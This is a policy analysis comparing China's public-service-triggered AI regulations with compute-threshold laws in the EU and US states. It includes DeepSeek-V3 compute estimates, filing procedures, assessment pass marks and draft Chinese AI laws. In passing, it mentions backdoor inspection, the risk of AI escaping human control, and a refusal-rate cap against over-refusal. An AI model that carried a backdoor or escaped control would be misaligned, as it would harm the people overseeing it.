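# China's rules on public AI services compared with regulation by training compute

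## Two triggers for AI regulation: training compute and public service

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) place special duties on certain developers, models or services, and governments differ in how they choose them. The European Union and California single out models by the amount of computation used to train them. China's first three AI regulations, in force from March 2022, January 2023 and August 2023, apply instead to services that companies offer to the public, whatever the size of the model behind them. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet content regulator, drafted all three.

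An AI model is a very large set of numbers that a computer has adjusted, using large amounts of data, until they produce useful outputs. The compute-based laws concern foundation models, which developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. A service, such as a chatbot or an image generator, is what people use, and it runs on a model. One model can power thousands of services, or none if its developer keeps it in-house. A rule about big models will therefore often cover different things from a rule about public services.

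### Three questions about any AI rule

The trigger of a rule is the fact that brings a developer, model or service under it. Rules can also differ in whether they regulate the model, the service or the company, and in whether their duties apply before training, before release or while people are using the product.

The trigger for an AI rule does not determine what the rule requires or which stage of a model's development it covers. California's law on the largest models, SB 53, applies to a developer as soon as it starts a large enough training run, but it does not require a permit for the run. Most of the developer's duties concern how it manages risk, and its public report on a new model is due only at release. China's 2023 regulation applies to chatbots that are open to the public, but it also covers the data used to train the models behind them.

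### How to count training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. This total is different from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the *George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 in a week would take about 53,000 of those chips, and more in practice, because chips run well below full speed in real training.

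Outsiders can estimate the total for a language model from two numbers that developers sometimes publish:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text, each a word or part of one, that the model processes. The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. The formula ignores some smaller computations, but it is accurate enough to show where a model falls in a range that spans several powers of ten.

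DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024 as an open-weight model (anyone can download and run it), makes a good worked example. Its technical report, by DeepSeek (2024), gives 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. There is a catch in the first number. The model has a "mixture-of-experts" design, which sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, so only 37 billion parameters do any work on a given token. Those active parameters are the ones to count:

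6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU's threshold and about a thirtieth of California's. Counting all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give 6 × 10^25, well over the EU threshold. The company's hardware records support the lower figure. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours for the main training run, which implies roughly 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. That rate is believable for the H800s it used, which are a generation newer than the A100.

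There is less agreement on which computation to include in the total. After the main run, or "pre-training", developers refine a model with further rounds of training. The EU's AI Act counts that later work and the computation used to generate artificial training data. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They estimate, based on 2024 models, that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pre-training compute, and they point out that other companies often fine-tune the same model many times. The choice makes little difference for DeepSeek-V3, whose later stages took less than 5% as many chip-hours as the main run. The published hours leave out earlier research and test runs, so 3.3 × 10^24 is best read as a low estimate. But to bring the model up to 10^25, DeepSeek would have had to use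 about twice the main run's compute on additional work that the EU counts.

### The thresholds and their legal status

Article 51 of the AI Act classifies models with "high impact capabilities" as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, an online copy of the law as of 27 July 2026, shows the same threshold after a round of amendments to the Act.

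Under guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive, a provider may contest the classification by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. The Commission can also classify a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, and the Act directs the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. On the estimate above, DeepSeek-V3 is not presumed to pose systemic risk, but the Commission could still classify it that way based on its capabilities or impact.

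Providers of models above the threshold must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. They must also notify the Commission. Article 52, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, has applied since 2 August 2025 and gives them two weeks from when the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will, so the duty can arise during training. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* sets a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for treating a model that can generate language as general-purpose. DeepSeek-V3's training compute was about 33 times that figure, which brings lighter duties on matters such as transparency and copyright.

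California uses its compute threshold as a definition rather than a rebuttable presumption. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained one or started to. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a new model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

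The strictest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliated companies. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon. They must also send the state summaries, by default every three months, of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, even if no customer has used those models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

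New York and Illinois have adopted the same pair of figures in laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The governor signed it in amended form in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* dates to 6 July 2026, adds yearly outside audits from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds no such requirement in the other two states. At the federal level there is only a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which keeps the 10^26 threshold and would set its higher tiers by spending on AI development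 as well as by revenue.

The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, which President Trump revoked on entering office in 2025. The order required companies to notify the federal government when they were developing models above the threshold, report how they protected them from theft, and share the results of "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* identifies the order as the first working example of a compute threshold.

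### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler's case for measuring training compute rests partly on its correlation with what models can do, since the computation is not dangerous in itself. Models trained with more compute make fewer prediction errors, and models that predict better tend to be able to do more, including more that is harmful. People also rely more widely on capable models, so the consequences are greater when one fails.

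The other part is practical, and it probably matters more. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, when nobody can yet test the model. An outside party, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. A developer who uses less compute to stay under the threshold generally gets a weaker model. Runs large enough to reach the threshold cost too much for universities and small firms, so the rule doesn't affect them.

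Heim and Koessler accept that compute is "an imperfect proxy for risk". Direct tests of a model's capabilities are a better guide to risk, but they are harder to carry out and come later. Heim and Koessler therefore conclude that a compute threshold should serve as an "initial filter" to select models for closer scrutiny, and that the results of that scrutiny should determine what precautions a developer has to take. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reaches much the same conclusion and adds that any threshold needs a mechanism for updating it.

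The laws fit this design fairly well. Crossing the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations leads to evaluations, and a provider can use evidence about capabilities to contest the label. California leaves more of the second stage to the companies, requiring each large developer to describe its own capability thresholds and how it tests against them. California's $500 million revenue test has a different purpose. Revenue is a weak indicator of how dangerous a company's model is, but the test limits the heaviest paperwork to firms that can afford it.

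### The public-service trigger

A public-service trigger applies later in a model's life, when a company offers an AI service to the general public. In the Chinese regulations, this means the public in mainland China. The rule does not cover research or in-house use. It requires no calculation of training compute, and it covers a chatbot that runs on a tiny model on the same terms as one that runs on the largest. Food hygiene law similarly covers a café because it serves customers, however small its kitchen. A compute threshold applies to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, whether or not the public uses them.

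The two triggers also relate to different sources of harm. Training compute is a proxy for what a model can do, while public availability is a proxy for how many people its outputs can reach. Reach matters a great deal to a regulator that mainly oversees online content. Heim and Koessler consider the number of users as a possible metric but reject it for the first filter because nobody knows the number before release. They suggest combining it with compute to catch the most widely used models.

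The EU regulates AI by use as well as by training compute, so governments do not divide neatly into a compute camp and a service camp. The AI Act's compute threshold for systemic risk is in Chapter V, which covers general-purpose models. Other chapters ban certain practices, set requirements for "high-risk" systems and impose transparency duties on some others, depending mainly on what people use the system for. A small model that helps an employer screen job applicants can be subject to heavier requirements in the EU than a far larger one that suggests recipes. Heim and Koessler themselves hold that most requirements in a full system of AI law should not depend on training compute. The EU and China differ in emphasis, since the EU added a compute threshold to rules about use, while China's first three regulations had no such threshold and started from the service.

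## What China's three regulations cover and require

The CAC and its partner ministries signed the three regulations on 31 December 2021, 25 November 2022 and 10 July 2023, so some sources date the first two to the calendar year before they took effect. The rules on recommendation algorithms created the algorithm registry, a government database where providers file information on their algorithms. The CAC publishes part of this database. The later rules on "deep synthesis" and generative AI required more companies to file in the same registry.

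### Recommendation algorithms (March 2022)

The rules on recommendation algorithms place duties on companies that use "algorithmic recommendation technology" to provide internet information services in mainland China. The definition covers search filtering, ranking, the dispatching of work and generated content as well as video feeds, according to *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a translation by DigiChina, a Stanford University project.

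Several articles concern what people see. Article 11 requires providers to set up ways for staff to intervene manually, and to display information that fits "mainstream value orientations" on front pages, trending lists and pop-up windows. Article 14 forbids them to use algorithms to manipulate trending lists or search rankings. Together, the two articles require a platform to steer its trending list towards officially approved content but forbid it to steer the list for its own ends.

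The other duties are more like consumer and labour law. Under Article 17, platforms must give users either an option that doesn't target their personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off, and must let them delete the tags attached to them. Article 21 bars unreasonable price differences based on a customer's habits or preferences. Article 20 requires companies that assign work by algorithm, such as food delivery platforms, to protect workers' pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that allocate orders and set pay and hours. It sets no minimum pay or maximum hours, so its effect depends on how officials apply it.

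These duties apply to every provider. Only providers that meet the public-opinion test, explained below, must also file in the registry and carry out a security assessment. If a provider fails to file or offers no off switch, and it refuses to correct the fault or the case is serious, it can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000), which is very little for a large platform.

### Deep synthesis (January 2023)

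Chinese regulators use "deep synthesis" to mean technology that generates or alters text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. The definition in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) includes question-and-answer dialogue as well as face-swapping and voice cloning, so chatbots came under a Chinese regulation seven months before the generative AI rules took effect.

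Providers must check users' real identities and review both user inputs and system outputs, by technical means or by hand. They must attach a technical marker to all generated content. If the content could mislead people, as with a cloned voice or a chatbot imitating a person, they must also add a visible label. Nobody may remove the labels. App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment and filing before listing it.

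Some duties also apply to companies that give "technical support" to a provider, for instance by supplying the model behind the provider's app. These companies must manage their training data securely and periodically review their algorithms. They must also file, which is clearer in the translation held by the legal database CYRILLA than in AGORA's.

### Generative AI (August 2023)

The generative AI rules were the first of the three to limit their scope to services for the public. Under Article 2, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), they apply to the use of generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Sun and Zeng write in *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation*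 that the two earlier regulations cover services for individuals, businesses or the general public. Neither the draft nor the final text of the generative AI rules defines "the public".

Article 22 defines a provider as anyone who offers a generative AI service, including through a programming interface (API) that lets other companies' software call the model. Under Article 20, the CAC can have services from abroad blocked if they break the rules.

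Article 7 requires providers to train with data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They must also take effective measures to improve the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of the training data. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing in the algorithm registry, but only for services that meet the public-opinion test.

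The CAC had published a much stricter draft in April 2023. According to DigiChina's translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), it applied to the "research, development, and use" of generative AI products. The July text dropped the reference to development and added the exemption for research and in-house use. This was probably not a major retreat, although it looks like one. Sun and Zeng consider the English misleading because the Chinese sentence covered these activities only when they were for providing a service to the public. PwC's *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) translates the clause the same way. On that reading, the draft also excluded a laboratory that kept its model to itself, and the final text only made this explicit.

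The accuracy requirements changed more. The draft required generated content to be "true and accurate", which no provider of a language model could promise, and required providers to guarantee the accuracy of their training data. Chinese companies and lawyers questioned whether that was technically possible. The final text requires providers to take effective measures to increase the accuracy of both, so a provider can comply even if its chatbot makes mistakes.

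The draft also required a security assessment for every public generative AI service. Seven Chinese scholars proposed limiting this requirement to services that meet the public-opinion test, and the final July version does so. It also removed a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced forbidden content, although providers must now report illegal content to the authorities. It dropped the draft's own fines, but penalties under other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, still apply. It no longer requires providers to check users' identities, but the deep synthesis rules, which cover chatbots, still do.

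### The public-opinion test and the route to a filing

A service meets the test if it has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". None of the three regulations defines the phrase, which comes from the CAC's 2018 provisions on security assessment. Those provisions list forums, blogs, chat rooms, live streaming and similar services, as well as any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or could mobilise people to act. The test depends on what a service makes possible, so the authorities need not show that anyone has used it for politics. A general chatbot open to everyone would be hard to exclude.

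Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained its own chatbot. The regulations and a CAC notice of November 2026, 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) (the name is the CAC's own, in Chinese), give roughly this route:

1. While only the company's staff use the chatbot, the generative AI rules do not apply.
2. When the company decides to open it to the public, it assesses the training data, the model's answers and its own safeguards.
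3. It applies through the local office of the CAC, and the national CAC completes the filing of the service. If the chatbot merely called a model that another company had already filed, the local office would register it instead.
4. The company also files in the algorithm registry within 10 working days of starting the service. It gives the type of algorithm, the field of use, a self-assessment report and the information it proposes to publish. If the papers are complete, officials have 30 working days to issue a filing number and publish the entry.
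5. The company displays the model's name and filing number prominently in the app or on its product page.
6. It reports changes to the registry entry within 10 working days, and repeats its safety assessment after important updates to the model.

In practice the assessment comes before launch, though the text is less clear. Article 17 omits the word "before", which was in the draft, and the deadline for the algorithm registry falls after the service has started. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the assessment as one that providers must pass before deployment, and the CAC has penalised companies that went online without one.

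### What the tests measure

The details are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of the standard by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The standard lists 31 risks and explains how to test for them. Before the tests in the table, a provider must sample each source of training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".

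| What the assessor tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | at least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type of data | at least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions designed to elicit risky content | 1,000 questions checked by hand and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | at least 90% acceptable on each check |
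| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | refuses at most 5% |

The requirement in the last row prevents a provider from passing with a model that simply refuses anything sensitive. Its question bank must include questions on China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as on gender, age and health.

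Most of the 31 risks are kinds of content. Eight fall under "socialist core values", among them subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information, and nine are forms of discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to other people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The question bank must have at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130 questions, about three quarters of them on politics or discrimination.

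The 90% pass mark is also an average across all questions. In a bank of 2,000 questions, 50 on the promotion of terrorism would make up 2.5%, so a model could fail all 50 and still pass that test.

None of the 31 risks is a dangerous capability in the sense of California's law. The tests do not measure whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack by itself or escape its developer's control. The question bank might well include a question about bombs, under terrorism or physical harm, but the assessor would check whether the answer was acceptable, not the extent of the model's knowledge. The standard does require providers to inspect the model for hidden backdoors, which is a security matter. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that China's rules mainly address content and security harms, not catastrophic risk. They take the standard's numerical pass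 marks as a sign that regulators are willing to impose "capability-based" safety standards. That seems generous, since the marks measure compliance and provide little information about capability.

The standard's GB/T label means it is recommended, so it is not itself binding law. But one purpose stated in its introduction is to support filing, so it is a natural guide for any company that wants a filing number. CSET's translators doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

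### How many services have filed

The CAC's list of filed generative AI services is separate from the algorithm registry. It gained 64 services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Another 446 in 2025 brought the total to 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 the official count had reached 1,245. A further 955 apps and features had been registered locally because they call a model that is already on file.

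Three of the 133 services filed in September and October 2026 run on the phone itself, and Apple extended its filing for Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops in November, according to 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). The security standard requires on-device models to have a built-in keyword filter that updates when the device goes online.

### Where the label "deployment-focused" fails

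Deployment triggers the generative AI rules, but once a company plans a public service, many of its duties concern stages before deployment.

A company cannot easily remove a bad source from a model that has already learned from it, so one that hopes to pass the checks has to screen its data before training begins. The standard also requires the people who label the data to be trained and pass an assessment, and it bars them from reviewing their own work. The model's answers are then tested before release.

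Companies must also disclose information about the algorithms and training data behind a service. They file each algorithm separately in the registry, with a self-assessment. Article 19 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023, in translation) requires them to explain the source, scale and type of their training data during an inspection. For a language model, the scale of the data is one of the two numbers in the formula for estimating training compute. Officials can therefore ask for that number, but no duty in the three regulations depends on it.

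### Later rules and enforcement

China has since added rules on the same pattern. Measures in force since September 2025 make the labelling duty more specific. Generated content needs a visible label, including when a user exports it, according to a set of enforcement cases from Xinhua, the state news agency (新华网, *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例*, 2026). The file's metadata must also carry a hidden label that identifies the provider and the item.

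Rules on human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that offer the public sustained emotional interaction while imitating a human personality, such as AI companions. Customer service bots, work assistants and study tools are not covered if they involve no such interaction, according to 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors or encourage emotional dependence. 张 and 蔡 (2026), in *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规*, report that a provider must submit a security assessment once it has a million registered users or 100,000 active users a month, among other circumstances. This threshold counts users instead of training compute, so it can apply only after a service has become popular.

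The companies behind the chatbots Doubao and Qwen announced that they would shut down user-built AI characters and agents on the day the rules took effect, and Tencent had withdrawn a similar feature from Yuanbao two weeks earlier. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University interviewed in *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长” 专家详解大厂“急刹车”后还有哪些难题* (宋 and 温, 2026), blamed these withdrawals on the cost of compliance and the vagueness of "emotional interaction". Xue said China regulates AI one use at a time.

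Enforcement reaches well beyond the big companies. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against misuse of AI, the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm 植德律师事务所. That is over six times the number of services and apps on the CAC's lists, though the figure doesn't show how many of them lacked a filing.

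Two of the cases that 新华网 reported in September 2026 involve small operators. A company in Sichuan ran a mini-program inside the WeChat app for AI chat and image generation. It had not added visible or hidden labels or met the security assessment requirements, and the authorities ordered it to take the program offline. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that passed users' questions on to several other companies' models, also without an assessment. The local CAC office gave it a warning and ordered it to fix the problem and deal strictly with the people responsible.

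## Why China began with services and what its draft AI laws would add

The order in which China wrote its AI rules looks odd from abroad. China started with recommendation algorithms, which hardly feature in international debates about governing AI, and "deep synthesis", a term few people outside China had heard. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, explains the order by tracing each term and requirement in the finished rules back to the officials, scholars, journalists or companies it came from.

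### News feeds, deepfakes and delivery workers

The term "algorithmic recommendation" first appeared in Chinese state media in 2017, during a Communist Party backlash against ByteDance's news apps, including Toutiao, whose algorithm chose stories for each reader. Personalised feeds took away some of the party's power to decide which stories everybody saw. Deepfakes raised a similar worry. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) describes how face-swap videos caught the public's attention and led regulators to treat faked content as a threat.

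Both worries are about what reaches the public. That and the choice of regulator go a long way to explain why the rules start with public services. The CAC exists to control online content, and it wrote the drafts before bringing in other ministries as co-signatories. The Ministry of Science and Technology, which deals mainly with research and development, signed neither of the first two regulations. If that ministry had been in charge, the rules would have been more likely to start with research and development.

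Other people then added their own concerns to the drafts. In 2020 a magazine article that drew on work by Chinese sociologists went viral in China. It described how algorithms put food delivery workers in danger through the routes and delivery times they set. Within a year the draft rules on recommendation algorithms included a provision on such workers. The ban on unreasonable price differences came from the government's 2021 crackdown on big technology platforms. Tencent, one of those platforms, popularised "deep synthesis" as a harmless-sounding replacement for "deepfakes".

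Sheehan finds no sign that President Xi Jinping directed any of this in detail. There is good evidence of where the provisions came from, since anyone can check the wording and the dates, but weaker evidence of why officials accepted some proposals and ignored others.

China also probably did not consider and reject a compute threshold for these rules. The first working example, President Biden's executive order, came in October 2023, more than two months after the last of the three regulations took effect.

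### How one rule led to the next

Sheehan also argues that China chose algorithms as its "point of entry" for regulation, rather than training data, computing power or the finished product. The main evidence is the algorithm registry. Some companies have had to make more than five filings for a single app because it uses separate algorithms to recommend videos, filter content and so on.

This claim holds up less well now than the others. A company may file an algorithm, but it has to file because of the service it offers and how that service could affect public opinion. Each entry in the CAC's newer list for generative AI is a service. Sheehan also acknowledged exceptions in 2023, such as the training data requirements and the many rules that concern only the content of the output.

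The second claim is that the rules are "vertical", meaning each covers a group of related applications, and "iterative", meaning the government quickly issues another when one proves inadequate. The CAC and its partners signed the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rules already covered generated text, but officials had written them with deepfakes in mind. A visible label is more useful on a faked video than on a chatbot's answer, and the rules did not cover services that run offline. The CAC published a new draft less than five months later. This speed makes compliance harder for companies, since a chatbot now has to follow two overlapping regulations.

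Finally, regulators reuse their tools. Once the registry existed, the next two regulations could require companies to file in it. In early meetings about the filings, CAC staff reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and company representatives resorted to metaphors. But by 2023 the CAC had a filing system and had gained some experience of questioning companies about their products. It had nothing comparable for measuring training runs, so another rule about services was easier to write.

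### Does confidence bring control?

Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan, in a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, offer a theory of when the rules get stricter. They argue that China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel behind. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods:

- **2017 to early 2020:** China wanted to catch up, invested heavily and regulated little.
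- **2020 to late 2022:** Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition and the economy recovered quickly from the first lockdowns. The government cracked down on technology companies and issued the first two AI regulations.
- **Late 2022 to early 2025:** ChatGPT showed that China had fallen behind, while growth slumped and the US restricted exports of advanced chips. The CAC softened its generative AI rules, and the government put off its plans for a national AI law.
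- **From early 2025:** The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek restored confidence in the technology, but the economy stayed weak.

The theory explains the softening of the generative AI rules between April and July 2023 well, but it fits the very strict April draft poorly, because the CAC wrote it when China had just discovered how far behind it was. Singer and Sheehan attribute the draft to the regulators' old habits, which scholars and companies then persuaded them to drop.

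A bigger difficulty is that technological confidence and economic growth rose and fell together until 2025, as the paper points out, so we can't tell from the record which drove policy. The paper also suggests a different reason for the easing. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden answer about Taiwan does less damage to the party than a post that millions share.

Events since then give the theory mixed support. China has introduced labelling rules, rules on AI companions and a large enforcement campaign, which all look like renewed control. By late October 2026 there were also new export controls on AI, although Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* judged that they would not end the release of open-weight models. But the CAC has approved new services faster every year. The final rules on AI companions were also softer than the draft in several respects, though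 stricter on children, according to the newsletter's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

Some of the new pressure for control comes from a sense of weakness, the opposite of what the theory predicts. On 13 September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced US models such as Anthropic's Mythos could pose serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chen called for China to strengthen AI security comprehensively. The theory probably explains content rules better than security rules. In either case it concerns how strict the rules are, and it gives no reason to expect a move from regulating services to regulating models.

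### A model law with a list of permits

Chinese legal scholars have proposed such a move. Their drafts have no legal force, but officials do borrow from scholars, as the changes to the generative AI rules showed.

A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, published a model AI law in August 2023 and has since revised it up to version 3.0. Its central device is a negative list of AI products and services, which a national AI authority would draw up based on their importance to the economy and society and the harm they could do if attacked or misused. Companies would need a permit before developing or providing anything on the list, and only a filing for anything else.

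The permit is the most demanding part because it would apply to development. None of China's first three regulations requires permission to train a model, nor does the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53. The list, which the authority would write and update, would determine how many developers need a permit. It could include medical uses, large models, or both.

The 2023 text also put special duties on developers of foundation models, because so many other companies build on those models. These developers would have to manage safety risks, set up a supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders, publish a yearly report on their social responsibility, and stop serving customers who seriously break the law. The duties would apply to foundation model developers regardless of how much compute they use for training.

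### The March 2024 draft and "critical AI"

A second group did mention compute in its complete draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), published on 16 March 2024. The lead drafter, Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, had earlier published an analysis titled "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". The draft also favours development. A long chapter on promoting the industry comes before any duties, and Article 24 would let developers train on copyrighted data without permission or payment in many cases.

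Article 2 applies the law to the "development, provision, and use" of AI in mainland China, and to activities elsewhere that may affect China's national security, its public interest or people's rights there. Because the law does not apply only to public services, a laboratory that kept its model private would still have some general duties, such as preventing security incidents, keeping logs of its development work and improving the quality of its training data. But it could start training without approval. The general risk assessment in Article 42 is due before a company provides a product or service, and Article 49 requires a licence only where another law or regulation does.

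Heavier duties would apply to "critical AI", which Article 50 defines as any of the following:

1. AI used in critical information infrastructure;
2. AI with a significant effect on personal rights such as life, freedom and dignity;
3. foundation models above an unspecified level of "compute, parameters, and scale of use";
4. other cases set out in laws and regulations.

The third item comes closer to a compute threshold than anything else in these texts, but it is far from usable as one because it gives no number for any of the three measures and doesn't define "compute." The word most naturally means training compute here, but elsewhere in the draft it mostly refers to computing capacity that the state should build and share out. The parameter count is also ambiguous because Article 50 doesn't specify whether to count all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3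 or only the active ones.

It is also unclear whether a model must reach all three levels or only one, and this matters more than the missing numbers. If high compute is enough, an enormous model used only by its developer's own engineers can be critical AI as soon as training ends, or even earlier. If a large scale of use is also required, the model cannot qualify until many people are using it, and the new category would work much like China's existing service trigger.

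The authorities might settle what the vague clause means in practice, because companies would not classify themselves. Article 62 would have the state identify critical AI and announce the results, and Article 61 would have regulators write grading standards and adjust them as the technology changes. In the EU, by contrast, a provider must notify the Commission when its model passes the training-compute threshold. The Chinese approach would spare companies from interpreting the clause, but regulators would first have to find out that a model exists, which is hard if its developer has not released it.

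Articles 51 to 57 contain the duties:

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | Developers and providers | Build security measures alongside the system; prefer "secure and trustworthy" equipment and services (users must do this too). Developers must also set rules for labelling data and audit the work |
| 52 | Developers and providers | Set up a dedicated security body; name a responsible person, publish that person's contact details and report them to the regulator |
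| 53 | Providers | Register within 7 working days of being told that their AI is critical |
| 54 | Developers and providers | Assess security risks at least once a year, in-house or through a third party; fix problems and report to the regulator |
| 55 | Developers and providers | Monitor risks and disclose them to users; give users a way to supervise the system |
| 56 | Developers and providers | Keep an emergency plan; act on it and report when an incident happens; interrupt operation if necessary |
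| 57 | Developers and providers | Report mergers, divisions and closures, and handle the AI as the regulator requires |

The scholars took much of this from China's 2021 regulation on critical information infrastructure, such as power grids and telecoms networks, much as the CAC had reused existing tools. That regulation already requires operators to have a dedicated security body, undergo a yearly assessment, use secure suppliers and report mergers.

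Because the duties are borrowed, they are also better suited to systems whose failure or sabotage would be dangerous than to models that are dangerous because they work well. The assessment in Article 42 covers bias, effects on the public interest and people's rights, security risks, ethics review and protective measures. A regulator could read "security risks" to include help with biological weapons, but Articles 50 to 57 do not require developers to test for it.

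### One law or many

Some Chinese scholars doubt that the country needs a single AI law and would rather continue with rules for each sector. They argue that a faulty medical system and a faulty car have little in common beyond the technology, and that the ministries overseeing hospitals and roads already understand the dangers. A statute is also harder to revise than a ministry's regulation, which matters when a rule can be out of date within five days. The sector approach is weakest for foundation models, which belong to no sector. No ministry is clearly responsible for a risk that arises before anyone has chosen a use for the model.

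Experts still propose a single AI law. One updated expert draft added protection for whistleblowers and widened ethics reviews, according to AI Safety in China. A group at Nanjing University has produced a third model law, and Concordia AI covered further expert drafts in October 2026.

### Where official policy stands

China still has no comprehensive AI law, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* confirms. In June 2023 the State Council, roughly China's cabinet, announced it would start preparing a draft for the legislature that year. It then delayed the plan and made smaller changes to existing rules. For example, a revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI, according to AI Safety in China.

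Among the binding rules, those on ethics review extend furthest into research. China's general ethics review rules, in force since December 2023, require universities, institutes and companies to submit sensitive research to an ethics committee, and some of it also needs a second review by outside experts. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China* lists two kinds of AI work that need this second review. One is developing models and applications with a capacity for "public mobilization" and for guiding social consciousness. The other is developing highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where safety or health is at risk.

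In 2026 China added ethics-review rules specifically for AI. Reviews can take place while a model is still a research project, so they can cover work that the generative AI rules exempt. But neither of the two categories depends on the size of the model. The first is essentially the public-opinion test applied earlier, and the second depends on autonomy and the setting.

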